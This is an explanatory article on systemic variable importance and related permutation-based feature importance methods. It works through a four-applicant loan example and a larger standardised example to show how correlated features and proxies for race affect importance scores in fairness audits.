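# Systemic variable importance: measuring a model's reliance on a feature through its correlated features

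## What an importance score is asked to measure

Systemic variable importance is a score for how strongly a predictive model depends on an input feature, including its dependence through correlated features. Albert Dorador introduced the name and a formula in December 2025. The score is one of many variable importance measures, which statisticians and auditors use to try to find out what drives a model's output. One intended use is to audit the fairness of a model that doesn't take race as an input but may still give racial groups different results.

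A *feature* is one column in a table of data, such as the income of each loan applicant. A *model* is a rule that turns an applicant's features into a *prediction*, such as a credit score. A *fitted model* has finished training, so its parameters (the weights inside the rule) no longer change. The *loss* measures how far the predictions are from the actual outcomes. A common choice is the squared error, the average of the squared differences. Many fitted models are *black boxes*, meaning that an outsider can send in data and see the prediction but not the rule. *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (Adler, Falk and colleagues, 2016) gives the usual reasons, including that the model is proprietary or that outsiders can access it only through a programming interface.

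In this example, a lender scores four loan applicants by adding two features, income and home value, each measured from 1 to 4 points. The lender also records which of two racial groups each applicant belongs to, but does not use it in the score. The last column shows how well each applicant later repaid, on the same scale as the score, so a perfectly accurate score would equal it.

| Applicant | Racial group | Income | Home value | Score | Repayment |
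|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | A | 3 | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| 4 | A | 4 | 3 | 7 | 8 |

Income and home value tend to rise together in this table. *Correlation* measures this tendency on a scale from −1 for perfect opposition through 0 to 1 for perfect agreement. Pearson's version multiplies each applicant's distance from the average income by their distance from the average home value, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the largest value it could reach given the spread of the two columns. Here that is 3 divided by 5, or 0.6. Spearman's version does the same with ranks, and since the figures here already are ranks, it also comes to 0.6. The two differ when a column contains extreme values. If the fourth applicant's income were 40 instead of 4, Pearson's correlation would drop to 0.29 and Spearman's would stay at 0.6. Dorador (2025), in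 *One Permutation Is All You Need*, suggests Spearman's version as the default.

*Permutation* means shuffling the values in one column while leaving the other columns unchanged. The column keeps its average and spread, but its values are now matched with the wrong applicants. *Permutation feature importance*, a page in the manual of the Python library scikit-learn, describes the standard method. It shuffles a single feature, runs the fitted model on the altered table, and records how far the model's performance falls. This doesn't require looking inside the model, so it works on black boxes. In the loan example, one possible shuffle swaps the incomes of the first two applicants with those of the last two. The incomes become 3, 4, 1, 2, and all four scores become 5.

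### Three questions about one feature

Dorador distinguishes three things people may mean when they ask how important a feature is. The first is how much the feature matters in the population, that is, in the real relationship between features and outcome. The second is how replaceable it is for a class of models, meaning how much worse a model of the same kind would do if the lender trained it without the feature. The third is how much one particular fitted model relies on the feature.

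The loan example gives a different answer each time. Suppose the lender fitted its formula on earlier customers, for whom income and home value counted equally, but repayment among the present four applicants is exactly twice the income figure. Income is then the only important feature in this population.

The lender has to train new formulas to answer the second question. A formula trained on both features would find the rule "twice the income" and make no error, so removing home value would lose nothing. Without income, the best straight-line formula based on home value has a squared error of 3.2, compared with 5 for predicting the average for everyone. Home value can therefore make up for a little over a third of what income provides, because the two correlate.

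The third question concerns the formula the lender uses, which gives the two features equal weight. Shuffling either income or home value moves an applicant's score by 1.25 points on average over all 24 possible orders of a column, so each feature accounts for half of the formula's reliance. Home value therefore matters as much as income to the applicants whose loans depend on this formula, even though it is worthless in the population and can be replaced without loss.

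These measurements are easy to confuse. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) calls the result of retraining "algorithm reliance" and points out that, because it compares two models, it does not measure how much either of them relies on the feature. The paper starts with "model reliance", which concerns a single fitted model, and then considers the range of reliance across all models in a class that predict nearly equally well. In the loan example, a lender willing to accept a squared error of 1 could use the existing formula or the rule "twice the income", and reliance on home value would range from half to none depending on that choice.

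The range is useful when the fitted model is unavailable. Fisher and colleagues applied it to COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts have used to estimate the risk of reoffending. Because they could not query COMPAS, they studied models that reproduced its published scores fairly well, and concluded that race, sex and their possible proxies were probably not the dominant factors. They state openly that this conclusion assumes at least one of their well-performing models relied on race and sex to the same degree as COMPAS did.

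Much of the disagreement over how a score should handle correlated features comes from differences over what the score should measure. In *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) focus on scientific discovery and treat the fitted model as a proxy for the process that generated the data. They propose that a feature should score zero exactly when it adds no information about the outcome beyond what the other features provide. In their example of house prices, the number of rooms and the surface area overlap, so an analyst looking for unique contributions may want to lower both scores, while one who only wants useful predictors may not. Dorador, by contrast, argues that a score for a fitted model's direct reliance on a feature should ignore correlation, because whether another model could do without the feature is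 irrelevant to what this one does.

Each position is sound for its own question. An auditor examining a lender's decisions needs to answer the third question, because the lender uses the fitted formula to accept or refuse people, however poor the formula is. That answer does not carry over to the other two questions, though. scikit-learn's documentation warns that a feature with little importance in a weak model may be highly predictive in a better one.

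### Lost accuracy and changed predictions

Even for a single fitted model, there are two ways to measure the effect of shuffling a feature's values. The older way compares the predictions with the true outcomes and calculates how much the loss increases. The other measures how much the predictions change, without using the outcomes.

Lost accuracy and changed predictions can rank features differently. The lender's formula misses each applicant's repayment by one point, so its squared error is 1. Shuffling income raises the average error over all orders to 4.5, an increase of 3.5, while shuffling home value raises it to 2.5, an increase of 1.5. Income is therefore more than twice as important as home value when measured by lost accuracy, even though the two are equal when measured by changed predictions. The formula treats both features alike, so the difference comes entirely from the outcomes,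 which follow income.

Importance can be negative when it is measured by lost accuracy, because shuffling a feature can reduce the model's error, but not when it is measured by the size of the change in predictions. Suppose a shuffle swaps the home values of applicants 1 and 2, and those of applicants 3 and 4. Home values are now 1, 2, 3, 4, and the model's predictions become 2, 4, 6, 8, which are all exactly right. The error falls from 1 to 0, so home value has an importance of −1. Measured by changed predictions, the same shuffle gives an importance of 1, because each prediction changed by one point.

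Averaging over many shuffles removes most negative scores that arise by chance, but some have a systematic cause. Fisher and colleagues describe a model that treats a feature as positively correlated with the outcome when the true correlation is negative. Such a model performs better once the feature is shuffled. They divide the new loss by the old one instead of subtracting, so values below 1 in their version correspond to negative scores. They add that such models are typically suboptimal and that a better one often exists in the same class.

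Dorador prefers changed predictions because negative scores are hard to interpret and do not convert easily into shares of a total. However, the resulting score does not measure whether relying on a feature improves the predictions, so a useless feature gets a high score if the model relies on it heavily. This is acceptable, even desirable, for an audit, because a model's reliance on a useless feature can still cause someone to be denied a loan.

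### Proxies, redlining and the missing attribute

A *protected attribute* is a personal characteristic that it would be unlawful or unfair to base a decision on. For US credit law, the consumer-law organisation NCLC lists age, race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, receipt of public assistance and exercise of certain consumer rights. The obvious way for a lender to comply is to leave these attributes out of the model. Researchers call this *fairness through unawareness*, which *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) defines as excluding all protected attributes from the decision-making process.

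However, other columns may carry the same information. A *proxy* is a feature that carries information about a protected attribute and can stand in for it. The classic case is *redlining*. Adler and colleagues describe a decision process that explicitly left out race but used the postcode, which is closely linked to race in a segregated city. This can happen without anyone intending it. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes a hypothetical bank that trains a model on twenty years of loans with no record of skin colour. If postcode correlates with racial origin, the model can still pick up the difference.

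Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, adds surnames and occupations to the list of seemingly neutral features that lenders have to watch, and measures a feature's "proxy capacity" by how well one can recreate the protected attribute from it. In the loan example, income has complete proxy capacity because every applicant with an income of 2 or less belongs to group B and everyone else belongs to group A. But proxy capacity is a property of the data, so a feature may predict race perfectly and still have no effect on a model that doesn't use it.

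A proxy can also be spread across many features. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, gives the example of visits to Pinterest, which at the time of writing had a small correlation with being female. One visit is weak evidence of a person's sex, but a browsing history with many such signals can predict it much more accurately. The textbook concludes that with many features the protected attribute is generally redundant, and that a model trained without it will be essentially equivalent because the other features contain the same information. Removing every suspected proxy would also remove many features that help predict repayment. Sharma gives the example of the length of a credit history, which is useful to an underwriter and may also be a proxy for age.

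Leaving the attribute out sometimes helps. Höltgen and Oliver (2025), in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, compared models with and without protected attributes on several datasets and found that the models without them could reach nearly the same accuracy with smaller differences between groups. Part of their explanation concerns logistic regression, a common method that adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability. A weight on group membership lowers the sum by the same amount for every member of the disadvantaged group. Even a modest reduction can change many decisions, because the conversion is steepest around a probability of one half, where the decision threshold usually is. Their results are compatible with the textbook's argument that dropping a column changes little when many other features encode it, since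 dropping it may change a good deal when few do.

An auditor therefore has to measure how much remains in a given model. The usual method, shuffling the race column, leaves the scores in the loan example at 3, 3, 7 and 7 because the formula does not use race. The importance of race is therefore zero, whether measured by lost accuracy or by changed predictions. Yet the average score is 7 in group A and 3 in group B. With this *group gap* of 4 points, a lender with a cut-off at 5 accepts both applicants from group A and refuses both from group B. Dorador also found zero importance for race on real mortgage applications from Boston, using a model that had no access to the applicant's race.

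Race correctly gets an importance score of zero if the question is whether the formula uses it. The gap in the lender's scores does not by itself prove unfair treatment, since repayment in the example also averages 7 in one group and 3 in the other. Credit scores, as Sharma notes, differ clearly between demographic groups, and practitioners still accept them. But the zero does not show whether the lender's scores depend on race through income and home value, because it would be the same if neither feature were connected with race.

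Dorador proposes systemic importance to fill this gap. The auditor shuffles the race column as before, but a propagation rule now also shifts income and home value, with larger shifts for features more strongly correlated with race. The fitted model scores the altered applicants, and the systemic importance of race is the resulting change in predictions as a share of the total for all features. Dorador compares this to the economic weight of Spain, which produces 8.7% of the European Union's GDP but may well matter more to the Union than that because of its trade and financial ties with France, Italy and Germany. In the loan example, exchanging the race labels of the two groups would now change all four scores, even though the formula doesn't include race.

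## Shuffling one feature: what single-feature scores do with correlation

The statistician Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance in 2001 for *random forests*, models that average the predictions of many decision trees. A decision tree sorts cases through a series of questions, such as whether income is above 2, until each case lands in a final group called a *leaf*. Its prediction is the average outcome of the training cases in that leaf. Each tree trains on a random sample of the rows, so it misses some of them, and these "out-of-bag" rows can serve as its test data. Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, set out Breiman's procedure, which for income would run as follows:

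1. Measure each tree's error on its out-of-bag rows.
2. Shuffle the income column within those rows and leave the other columns alone.
3. Run the same tree on the altered rows and measure the error again.
4. Subtract the first error from the second, and average the differences over all trees.

Only the use of out-of-bag rows is specific to forests, and Fisher and colleagues extended the idea to any fitted model and any loss. Vebman (2023), in *Quantifying the Reliance of Black-Box Decision-Makers on Variables of Interest*, describes the shuffle in terms of two people picked at random. With two applicants, the shuffle replaces the first applicant's income with the second's, then compares the prediction for the altered row with what the first applicant actually did. This is meant to break the link between income and repayment, but it also breaks the link between income and home value. Most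 of the disagreement about permutation importance concerns this second effect.

Carolin Strobl and colleagues proposed *conditional permutation* in 2008 to keep the second link. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (Zhu and Apley, 2025) describes how it works in a forest. The analyst picks the features that correlate strongly with income. Each tree's split points on those features divide the applicants into bins, and the analyst shuffles income only within each bin. An applicant with an expensive home therefore receives the income of someone else with an expensive home. The score measures conditional importance, which is what income contributes beyond the information in the other features.

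*LOCO* (leave-one-covariate-out) is the retraining method that Fisher and colleagues call algorithm reliance. The analyst trains a new model without the income column and records how much the error increases.

### The loan example with many applicants

Four applicants are too few to show clearly how correlation affects these scores, so suppose the lender now has many thousands. The lender standardises each column by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of spread. Income (x₁) and home value (x₂) now each have an average of 0 and a variance (the average squared distance from the average) of 1. Their correlation is 0.8. The lender's score is still their sum, f = x₁ + x₂. The lender also holds a protected attribute, A, which the formula does not use. A has a correlation of 0.5 with income and 0.4 with home value.

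Shuffling income replaces x₁ with another applicant's income, x₁′. Home value stays the same and cancels out, so the score changes by x₁′ − x₁. This change squared is x₁′² − 2x₁x₁′ + x₁². The two squares each average 1, and the middle term averages 0 because the two incomes belong to unrelated people. The mean squared change is therefore 2. Home value also gets 2 by the same steps. A gets 0 because shuffling it never changes a score.

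This calculation does not use the correlation of 0.8. The result also holds for lost accuracy if the lender chose the weights by least squares, which minimises the squared error on the training data. Hooker and Mentch proved in *Please Stop Permuting Features* (2019) that the average increase in squared error on those data then equals the mean squared change in the predictions.

For conditional permutation, consider only applicants with the same home value. If the relationship is linear, their incomes average 0.8 times that home value and have a variance of 1 − 0.8², or 0.36. Swapping incomes within this group gives a mean squared change of twice the variance, 2(1 − 0.64) = 0.72. Home value again gets the same score as income, and A again gets 0. (Holding A fixed as well would lower the score of income slightly further, to 0.64.)

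LOCO needs outcomes, so suppose that repayment equals the score plus unrelated noise. Without income, the best formula is 1.8x₂, because home value also carries information about income. This formula misses the score by x₁ − 0.8x₂, which has a mean square of 0.36, exactly half the conditional score. The conditional score is twice as large because conditional permutation replaces income with another person's income, which has its own random variation, while retraining replaces it with the best available guess. A gets 0 here too, since a formula trained on all three columns would give it no weight.

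The table shows how the scores for income and home value depend on the correlation between them.

| Score | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 | Correlation 0.95 | Score of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Conditional permutation | 2 | 1.5 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0 |
| LOCO | 1 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0 |

In all of these rows, income and home value each account for half of the total. The lower conditional scores matter when the formula contains a feature outside the correlated pair. Suppose the lender adds years in the current job, with a weight of 0.7 and no correlation with the other two features. Its importance score is 2 × 0.7² = 0.98 with either kind of shuffling. Ordinary shuffling ranks it well below income. Conditional permutation ranks it above income, even though a one-point change in income changes the lender's score more. Zhu and Apley give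 a general version of this example and call the ranking misleading.

Conditional permutation lowers the scores of the features that the formula uses and still gives A a score of zero. It uses the correlations only to decide which values may replace a feature's original ones. When it shuffles A, it leaves income and home value unchanged, so the lender's score does not change either.

### What happens during training

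In the table, the formula's weights stay at 1 whatever the correlation, but in practice weights come from training, and correlation affects them. Gregorutti and colleagues worked out this effect for *additive* models, in which each feature makes a separate contribution to the prediction. They proved that a feature's permutation importance is twice the variance of its contribution, which gives the 2 in the loan example.

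They then varied the correlation between the features while keeping each feature's correlation with the outcome fixed. For two standardised features that each have a correlation of t with the outcome and c with each other, the best linear formula gives each a weight of t/(1 + c), so the importance of each is 2(t/(1 + c))². With t at 0.7, the importance falls from 0.98 when the features are uncorrelated to 0.30 when they correlate at 0.8. Each feature is as informative on its own as before, but its importance falls because the formula splits the weight between them.

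The drop is steeper in larger groups. If p features all have pairwise correlation c, the importance of each is 2(t/(1 − c + pc))². At t = 0.7 and c = 0.5, this is 0.44 in a pair and 0.03 in a group of ten. Negative correlation raises the scores, because the model then needs both features to explain the outcome.

A ranking by permutation importance can therefore put the best predictors below weaker ones. Gregorutti and colleagues simulated two strong predictors with a correlation of 0.9, alongside four weaker predictors that were related only to the outcome. The two strong predictors initially ranked below all four weaker ones. After the procedure dropped one of the pair and retrained the forest, the other ranked first. They advise people who use the scores to select features to recompute them after every removal.

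The proofs concern the ideal predictor, not a forest trained on limited data. At the time, nobody had proved that the scores from Breiman's forests converge to the theoretical values when features are correlated, but in the paper's simulations the average scores followed the theoretical curves closely.

An auditor can learn more from these results about the model than about the score. If a lender's formula gives income a small weight because home value carries similar information, the formula relies less on income, and shuffling measures this correctly.

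### Rows that no applicant could have

Hooker and Mentch conclude that shuffling gives correlated features too much importance, which seems to contradict the previous conclusion. But they held the weights in the true relationship fixed, whereas Gregorutti and colleagues held the correlations with the outcome fixed. Hooker and Mentch also focus on what flexible models do outside their training data.

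Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome as a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Five features had a weight of 1, one had no effect, and the others had weights of 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. The first two features, both with a weight of 1, had a correlation of either 0 or 0.9, and the rest were independent. They trained a random forest, a small neural network and a linear regression on 2,000 rows at a time and averaged the importance rankings over 50 repetitions.

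With no correlation, all three types of model ranked the features correctly. At a correlation of 0.9, the linear regressions still did, but the forests and the neural networks ranked the correlated pair above the other features with a weight of 1, and often above the feature with a weight of 1.2. The ranking was therefore wrong only when flexible models were trained on correlated features.

Hooker and Mentch attribute this to *extrapolation*, predicting for inputs unlike any in the training data. Their simplest example is a model that uses both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women, so the importance score depends partly on predictions for people who do not exist.

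The loan example has a milder form of the problem. If both features follow a bell curve, income and home value differ by more than 1.9 points for about 3 in 1,000 real applicants, but for about 180 in 1,000 rows after shuffling. The formula x₁ + x₂ still works on these rows because it adds the two numbers in the same way everywhere, whereas a forest has no formula to apply beyond its data.

In a second simulation, the outcome depended only on the first feature, but an irrelevant second feature, correlated with it at 0.9, also scored as important in the forest. The training points lay along a diagonal band, and shuffling scattered them over the whole square. Any leaf that reaches into an empty corner of the square averages training points from the band, which can differ from the original row in both features. The prediction therefore changes, which raises the irrelevant feature's score. Neural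 networks failed for a different reason. Their predictions in the empty corners varied widely from one trained network to the next, and this variation also counts as importance.

Vebman has the same difficulty in its theory. The ideal prediction for a row is the average outcome of all cases with those feature values. If two yes-or-no features are never equal in the population, shuffling one can still produce rows in which they are equal, and those rows have no average outcome. Vebman has to rule these cases out by assumption before defining reliance. *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness* (2021) argues against changing a model's inputs altogether, partly because the analysis can depend on very unreasonable combinations of values.

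Hooker and Mentch also compared two feature rankings on hourly bicycle rental data. Temperature ranked high under Breiman's procedure but low when they trained a new forest after shuffling temperature. This evidence is weaker than the simulations because the two rankings would differ even if extrapolation caused no error. The new forest can draw on other features that carry the same information as temperature.

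### Repairs and their costs

Conditional permutation avoids most of the impossible rows, but only when the bins are narrow. Zhu and Apley point out that a feature correlated with many others needs bins defined by all of them, and these bins must be wide to contain enough rows to shuffle. Some extrapolation then remains. Gregorutti and colleagues add that the method takes too much computation to be practical with several hundred features.

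*Knockoffs* are a more recent tool for the same purpose. A knockoff of income is an artificial column that relates to home value exactly as income does, but is otherwise as unrelated to income as possible. The analyst replaces income with its knockoff and measures the loss of accuracy, which is called conditional predictive impact. Liang, Jemielita and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in Variable Importance Ranking Under Correlation*, tested this score on Hooker and Mentch's ten-feature example, with 1,000 simulated datasets for each level of correlation. With a correctly specified linear regression, the correlated pair ranked correctly up to a correlation of 0.5 and too low above that. With random forests, the pair ranked too high below 0.5 and too low above it.

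They also explained the break by proving that, for two features with a positive correlation of c, the knockoff is uncorrelated with its original only while c is at most 0.5. Above that, the knockoff and its original have a correlation of 2c − 1. In the loan example, the knockoff of income must correlate with home value at 0.8, as income does, so income and its knockoff can't be unrelated. Their correlation is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. Replacing income with its knockoff gives a mean squared change of 2(1 − 0.6) = 0.8, close to the 0.72 from conditional permutation and far from the 2 from shuffling. Liang and colleagues conclude that there is "no free lunch" when features correlate strongly.

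Other repairs are meant to undo the deflation. Hooker and Mentch suggest dividing a conditional score by the variance a feature has left once the others are known. In the loan example, dividing LOCO's score of 0.36 by the remaining variance, also 0.36, gives 1, the square of the weight in the formula. They warn that the correction is exact only for linear models. *Fair Feature Importance Scores via Feature Occlusion and Permutation* (2026) suggests shuffling several correlated features together.

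Zhu and Apley's own method moves each feature in small steps. For income, it divides the range into short intervals. For each applicant, it computes how much the model's prediction would change if income moved from the lower end of the applicant's interval to the upper end while everything else stayed the same. The rows used in this calculation are all close to real applicants. The method averages the changes within each interval, then adds up the averages from the lowest interval to the highest. The running total gives a curve for the effect of income, and the variance of that curve is the importance of income. A more elaborate version follows many separate paths, so that it also captures effects that depend on the other features. In the loan example, the curve is a straight line with a slope of 1, so income gets a score of 1 at any correlation.

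This method avoids both extrapolation and deflation. In Zhu and Apley's tests, its rankings agreed closely with those from shuffling when the model extrapolated well, and were closer to the truth than shuffling's when it extrapolated poorly. But the method still gives A a score of 0. Zhu and Apley list this among the properties that any such score should have, because they want to know how each feature enters the fitted function mathematically.

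### Which score estimates what

Reyero Lobo and colleagues show that under squared error, with unlimited data and a perfect model, LOCO and half of the conditional permutation score converge to the same number, although textbooks put the two methods in separate families. This is why the loan example gave 0.36 for LOCO and 0.72 for conditional permutation.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues quote an objection from Christoph Molnar, who wrote a widely used textbook on interpretable machine learning, that the two scores mean different things because conditional permutation examines one model while LOCO compares models. They accept that retraining makes a practical difference, but they treat both scores as estimates of one underlying quantity because they are interested in the process behind the data.

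Molnar's distinction matters in an audit whenever the model is wrong. If repayment follows income alone, as it did among the four applicants, LOCO gives home value a score of 0. But home value's conditional score under the lender's formula, measured by how much the predictions change, is still 0.72. The two scores agree only if the formula in use is also the best one available.

Even plain shuffling comes close to a conditional measure when the model is ideal. Vebman proves that with squared error and the ideal predictor, shuffling a feature can never reduce the loss, and leaves it unchanged exactly when the feature adds no information about the average outcome beyond what the other features provide. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove a similar result and attribute it to training, because a model that has learned the true relationship does not use a feature that adds nothing. They treat extrapolation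 as a problem with estimating the score rather than with its definition.

*Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (2023) analyses the linear case and finds that the permutation importance of an irrelevant but correlated feature does not shrink to zero as the test set grows. More test data only make the measurement of the fitted model more precise, including any weight the model gives the feature by mistake. The paper counts this result as a false positive, which is right for a scientist looking for the causes of an outcome, but for an auditor the finding is correct because the model does use the feature.

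The same ambiguity affects a test in *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 paper by Cickovic and Serafino of the Bank of England. They generated datasets of 50,000 rows and 50 features in which the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. The features were independent in one version and mostly weakly correlated in the other, with a median correlation of about 0.20. Cickovic and Serafino fitted linear regressions, random forests, gradient-boosted trees and neural networks, and applied permutation importance and three other popular explanation methods. Over 500 repetitions, they compared each method's ranking of the top ten features with the ranking by true weight.

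Agreement was close to 1 with independent features. With correlated features, the median typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and agreement was negative in some runs. A single importance ranking can therefore badly mislead anyone who uses it to learn what drives an outcome, even when correlations are no stronger than those in ordinary credit data. The implications for an audit are less clear, because the true weights describe how the data arose, and a fitted model may have learned different ones. A score that described such a model perfectly would still count as wrong in this test.

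### How far the fitted model justifies the shuffle

Dorador defends plain shuffling against critics including Strobl and Hooker. In Dorador's view, ignoring correlation is "not a bug, but a feature" because the score concerns one fitted model, while LOCO correctly measures something else.

This is a good reply to the complaint that shuffling fails to discount shared information. In the loan example, the formula adds income at full weight, so a score that falls from 2 to 0.20 as the correlation rises to 0.95 no longer describes the formula. Zhu and Apley agree on this point and consider the underestimation as serious a fault as extrapolation.

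The complaint about impossible rows is separate. It is true that a fitted model's predictions for such rows are still facts about the model, but this only partly answers the complaint, because those predictions can dominate the importance score. Suppose a second lender uses x₁ + x₂ and adds 5 points whenever income and home value differ by more than 1.9. Only about 3 in 1,000 real applicants would get a different score from the two lenders. Shuffling income, however, triggers the bonus in about 18% of rows. This more than triples income's importance, from 2 to about 6.5 in mean squared change, because of a rule that affects very few real applicants. With conditional permutation, the importance score stays below 0.9.

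Dorador's experiments mostly avoid the conditions under which extrapolation does harm, so they don't settle the matter. In the 192 simulated scenarios, which compare importance scores with a known truth, every fitted model is a linear or logistic regression, even where the simulated outcome is not linear. Hooker and Mentch had found that shuffling ranks features correctly in linear models. The correlations between features are also no higher than 0.3. At that level, about 11% of real applicants in the loan example would already have a gap of more than 1.9 between income and home value, so a shuffle that raises the figure to 18% creates few rows unlike the real ones. Dorador writes that testing stronger correlations did not seem necessary. Dorador does apply the method to random forests on two real datasets, but compares the results with the forests' built-in importance scores and concedes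 that these may not count as the truth.

Dorador's choice of shuffle makes the problem slightly worse. The method uses a single shuffle, instead of many random ones, that moves every value halfway round the ranking, so the lowest income goes to someone in the middle and a middle income goes to someone at the bottom or the top. The mean squared gap between income and home value is 0.4 among the real applicants, 2 after a random shuffle, and about 2.5 after the halfway shift.

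The defence therefore holds for additive formulas like the lender's, where a given change in income has the same effect in a realistic row as in an impossible one. For a forest or a neural network with strongly correlated inputs, an auditor would need to check how many shuffled rows fall outside the data, or compare the result with that of a method that stays close to real applicants.

The score of A remains zero whichever side is right about income and home value, as it did for race among the four applicants. *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness* treats this as a second reason to reject methods that change a model's inputs. Cickovic and Serafino give the example of the Apple Card, a credit card that drew complaints in 2019 because women appeared to receive lower credit limits than men with similar profiles. Sex was not an explicit input to the model, so shuffling it would not have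 changed the model's predictions.

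## The definition of systemic variable importance and how it is computed

Dorador designed systemic importance for *stress-testing*, working out how a model would behave if its inputs went wrong. This aim fits Dorador's background, which includes earlier work on financial risk at the European Central Bank, according to EuroSciPy's *From Black to White Boxes* (2026), the programme entry for a tutorial on Dorador's software.

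Inputs can go wrong because the population changes, a sensor fails, someone makes a mistake or an attacker tampers with the data. Dorador argues that such problems rarely affect only one feature. In closely linked systems such as financial markets, they spread to related features, as trouble in Spain's economy would spread to its trading partners. In the loan example, a recession that cuts incomes would probably lower home values too, an effect that shuffling income alone misses. LOCO lowers the score of a well-connected feature, but Dorador wants a stress test to raise it because a fault there can do more damage.

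### The procedure

The auditor needs a table of applicants and a way to get predictions from the fitted model. Every column must be numeric or numerically coded, and the table must include race even if the model does not use it as an input. Dorador uses rows held back from training, but only by convention, since even an overfitted model relies on its features to a definite degree.

1. Choose a cut-off for correlations. Fill a table with independent random numbers from a bell curve, calculate the absolute correlation between every pair of columns, and take the value that 90% of these correlations fall below.
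2. Calculate Spearman's correlation between every pair of features in the real table.
3. Pick a feature j and sort its n values. Give each row the value that lies n/2 ranks higher, rounding n/2 down and continuing from the bottom of the ranking after reaching the top.
4. Find every other feature k whose correlation with j exceeds the cut-off in absolute size. In each row, replace xₖ with xₖ + cor(k, j) × (xⱼ′ − xⱼ), where xⱼ is the old value of feature j and xⱼ′ the new one.
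5. Run the fitted model on the altered table and average the absolute changes in its predictions. This average is the raw systemic score of feature j.
6. Restore the table, do the same for every other feature, and divide each raw score by the sum of all of them, so that the final scores add up to 1.
7. Run steps 3, 5 and 6 again without step 4 to get the direct scores. The indirect part of a feature's score is its systemic score minus its direct score.

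The disturbance spreads only once. If a change in income changes home value, the change in home value does not then change any other feature. Dorador leaves dependence among more than two features to future work.

In the formal definition, a disturbance spreads from the feature of interest to the other features. An informal summary in the same paper describes the reverse, in which disturbances in all the other features spread to the feature of interest. Code for the method should follow the formal definition, because only that version can give a positive score to a feature the model does not use, as happens in Dorador's mortgage example.

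### Four applicants by hand

We can try this on the four applicants from the first loan example. Ignoring the cut-off for now, the lender's score is income plus home value, which have a correlation of 0.6 with each other. If we code race as 0 for group B and 1 for group A, it has a correlation of 0.89 with both income and home value.

With four rows, the shift is two ranks. The incomes 1, 2, 3, 4 become 3, 4, 1, 2, so the two lower incomes rise by 2 points and the two higher ones fall by 2. Home value moves in the same direction by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points.

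| Applicant | Income | Home value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 → 3 | 2 → 3.2 | 3 → 6.2 |
| 2 | 2 → 4 | 1 → 2.2 | 3 → 6.2 |
| 3 | 3 → 1 | 4 → 2.8 | 7 → 3.8 |
| 4 | 4 → 2 | 3 → 1.8 | 7 → 3.8 |

Every score changes by 3.2 points, compared with 2 points when only income changes. The rule also changes the race codes, but the lender's formula doesn't use them. The results for home value and income are the same because the two columns contain the same four values and have equal weight.

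The shift changes each applicant's race value from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Income and home value each rise by 0.89 points for applicants 1 and 2 and fall by the same amount for applicants 3 and 4. The scores of the first two applicants rise from 3 to 4.79 and those of the last two fall from 7 to 5.21, so every score changes by 1.79.

| Feature | Change when moved alone | Direct share | Change with propagation | Systemic share | Indirect part |
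|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 2 | 50% | 3.2 | 39.1% | −10.9 points |
| Home value | 2 | 50% | 3.2 | 39.1% | −10.9 points |
| Race | 0 | 0% | 1.79 | 21.8% | +21.8 points |

Race now accounts for more than a fifth of the total, although the formula does not use it. This share depends on how step 5 measures change. Dorador uses absolute changes by default, but most of the paper's experiments use squared changes, which would reduce race's share in this example to 13.5%.

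### The half-rank shift

Dorador's half-rank shift is a single fixed rearrangement, so it takes less time than the usual ten or so random shuffles and gives the same answer on every run. It is optimal by a *max-min* criterion, meaning that of all possible rearrangements it makes the smallest move as large as possible. A random shuffle leaves one value in place on average, however long the column, and moves others only slightly.

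The half-rank shift moves every value in a sorted column at least n/2 places, rounded down. No rearrangement can achieve a larger minimum move, because the middle value has only about n/2 places on either side of it.

The half-rank shift also maximises the smallest change in any row when the analyst measures changes in the feature's own units. If n is even, any block of n/2 + 1 neighbouring values in the sorted column leaves only n/2 − 1 values outside it. At least two rows in the block must therefore receive a value from inside it, and neither can change by more than the block's width. So no rearrangement can change every row by more than the width of the narrowest block. The half-rank shift reaches this limit because it swaps the values at the two ends of every block.

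But making the smallest move large does not necessarily remove the information in a column. Suppose incomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The shift raises incomes in the lower half by 0.5 and lowers those in the upper half by 0.5, so the mean squared change is 0.25. For any rearranged column, the mean squared change equals 2 × variance × (1 − r), where r is the correlation between the old and new columns. The variance here is 1/12, so 0.25 = (1 − r)/6 and r = −0.5.

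A random shuffle gives a correlation of about 0 between the original and shuffled columns. The half-rank shift partly reverses the column, since applicants with below-average incomes get above-average ones. The correlation is about −0.3 if incomes follow a bell curve, and −0.6 for the four applicants.

The half-rank shift therefore measures something different from the average over random shuffles. *FORTE* (Arun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for finding removable features in Pinterest's recommendation models. By contrast with the half-rank approach, it treats all shuffles equally, so the natural target is the average over all of them. A single random shuffle gives an unbiased estimate of that average, and averaging over more shuffles only reduces the noise. For income among the four applicants, the average over all shuffles is 1.25 points, while the half-rank shift gives 2.

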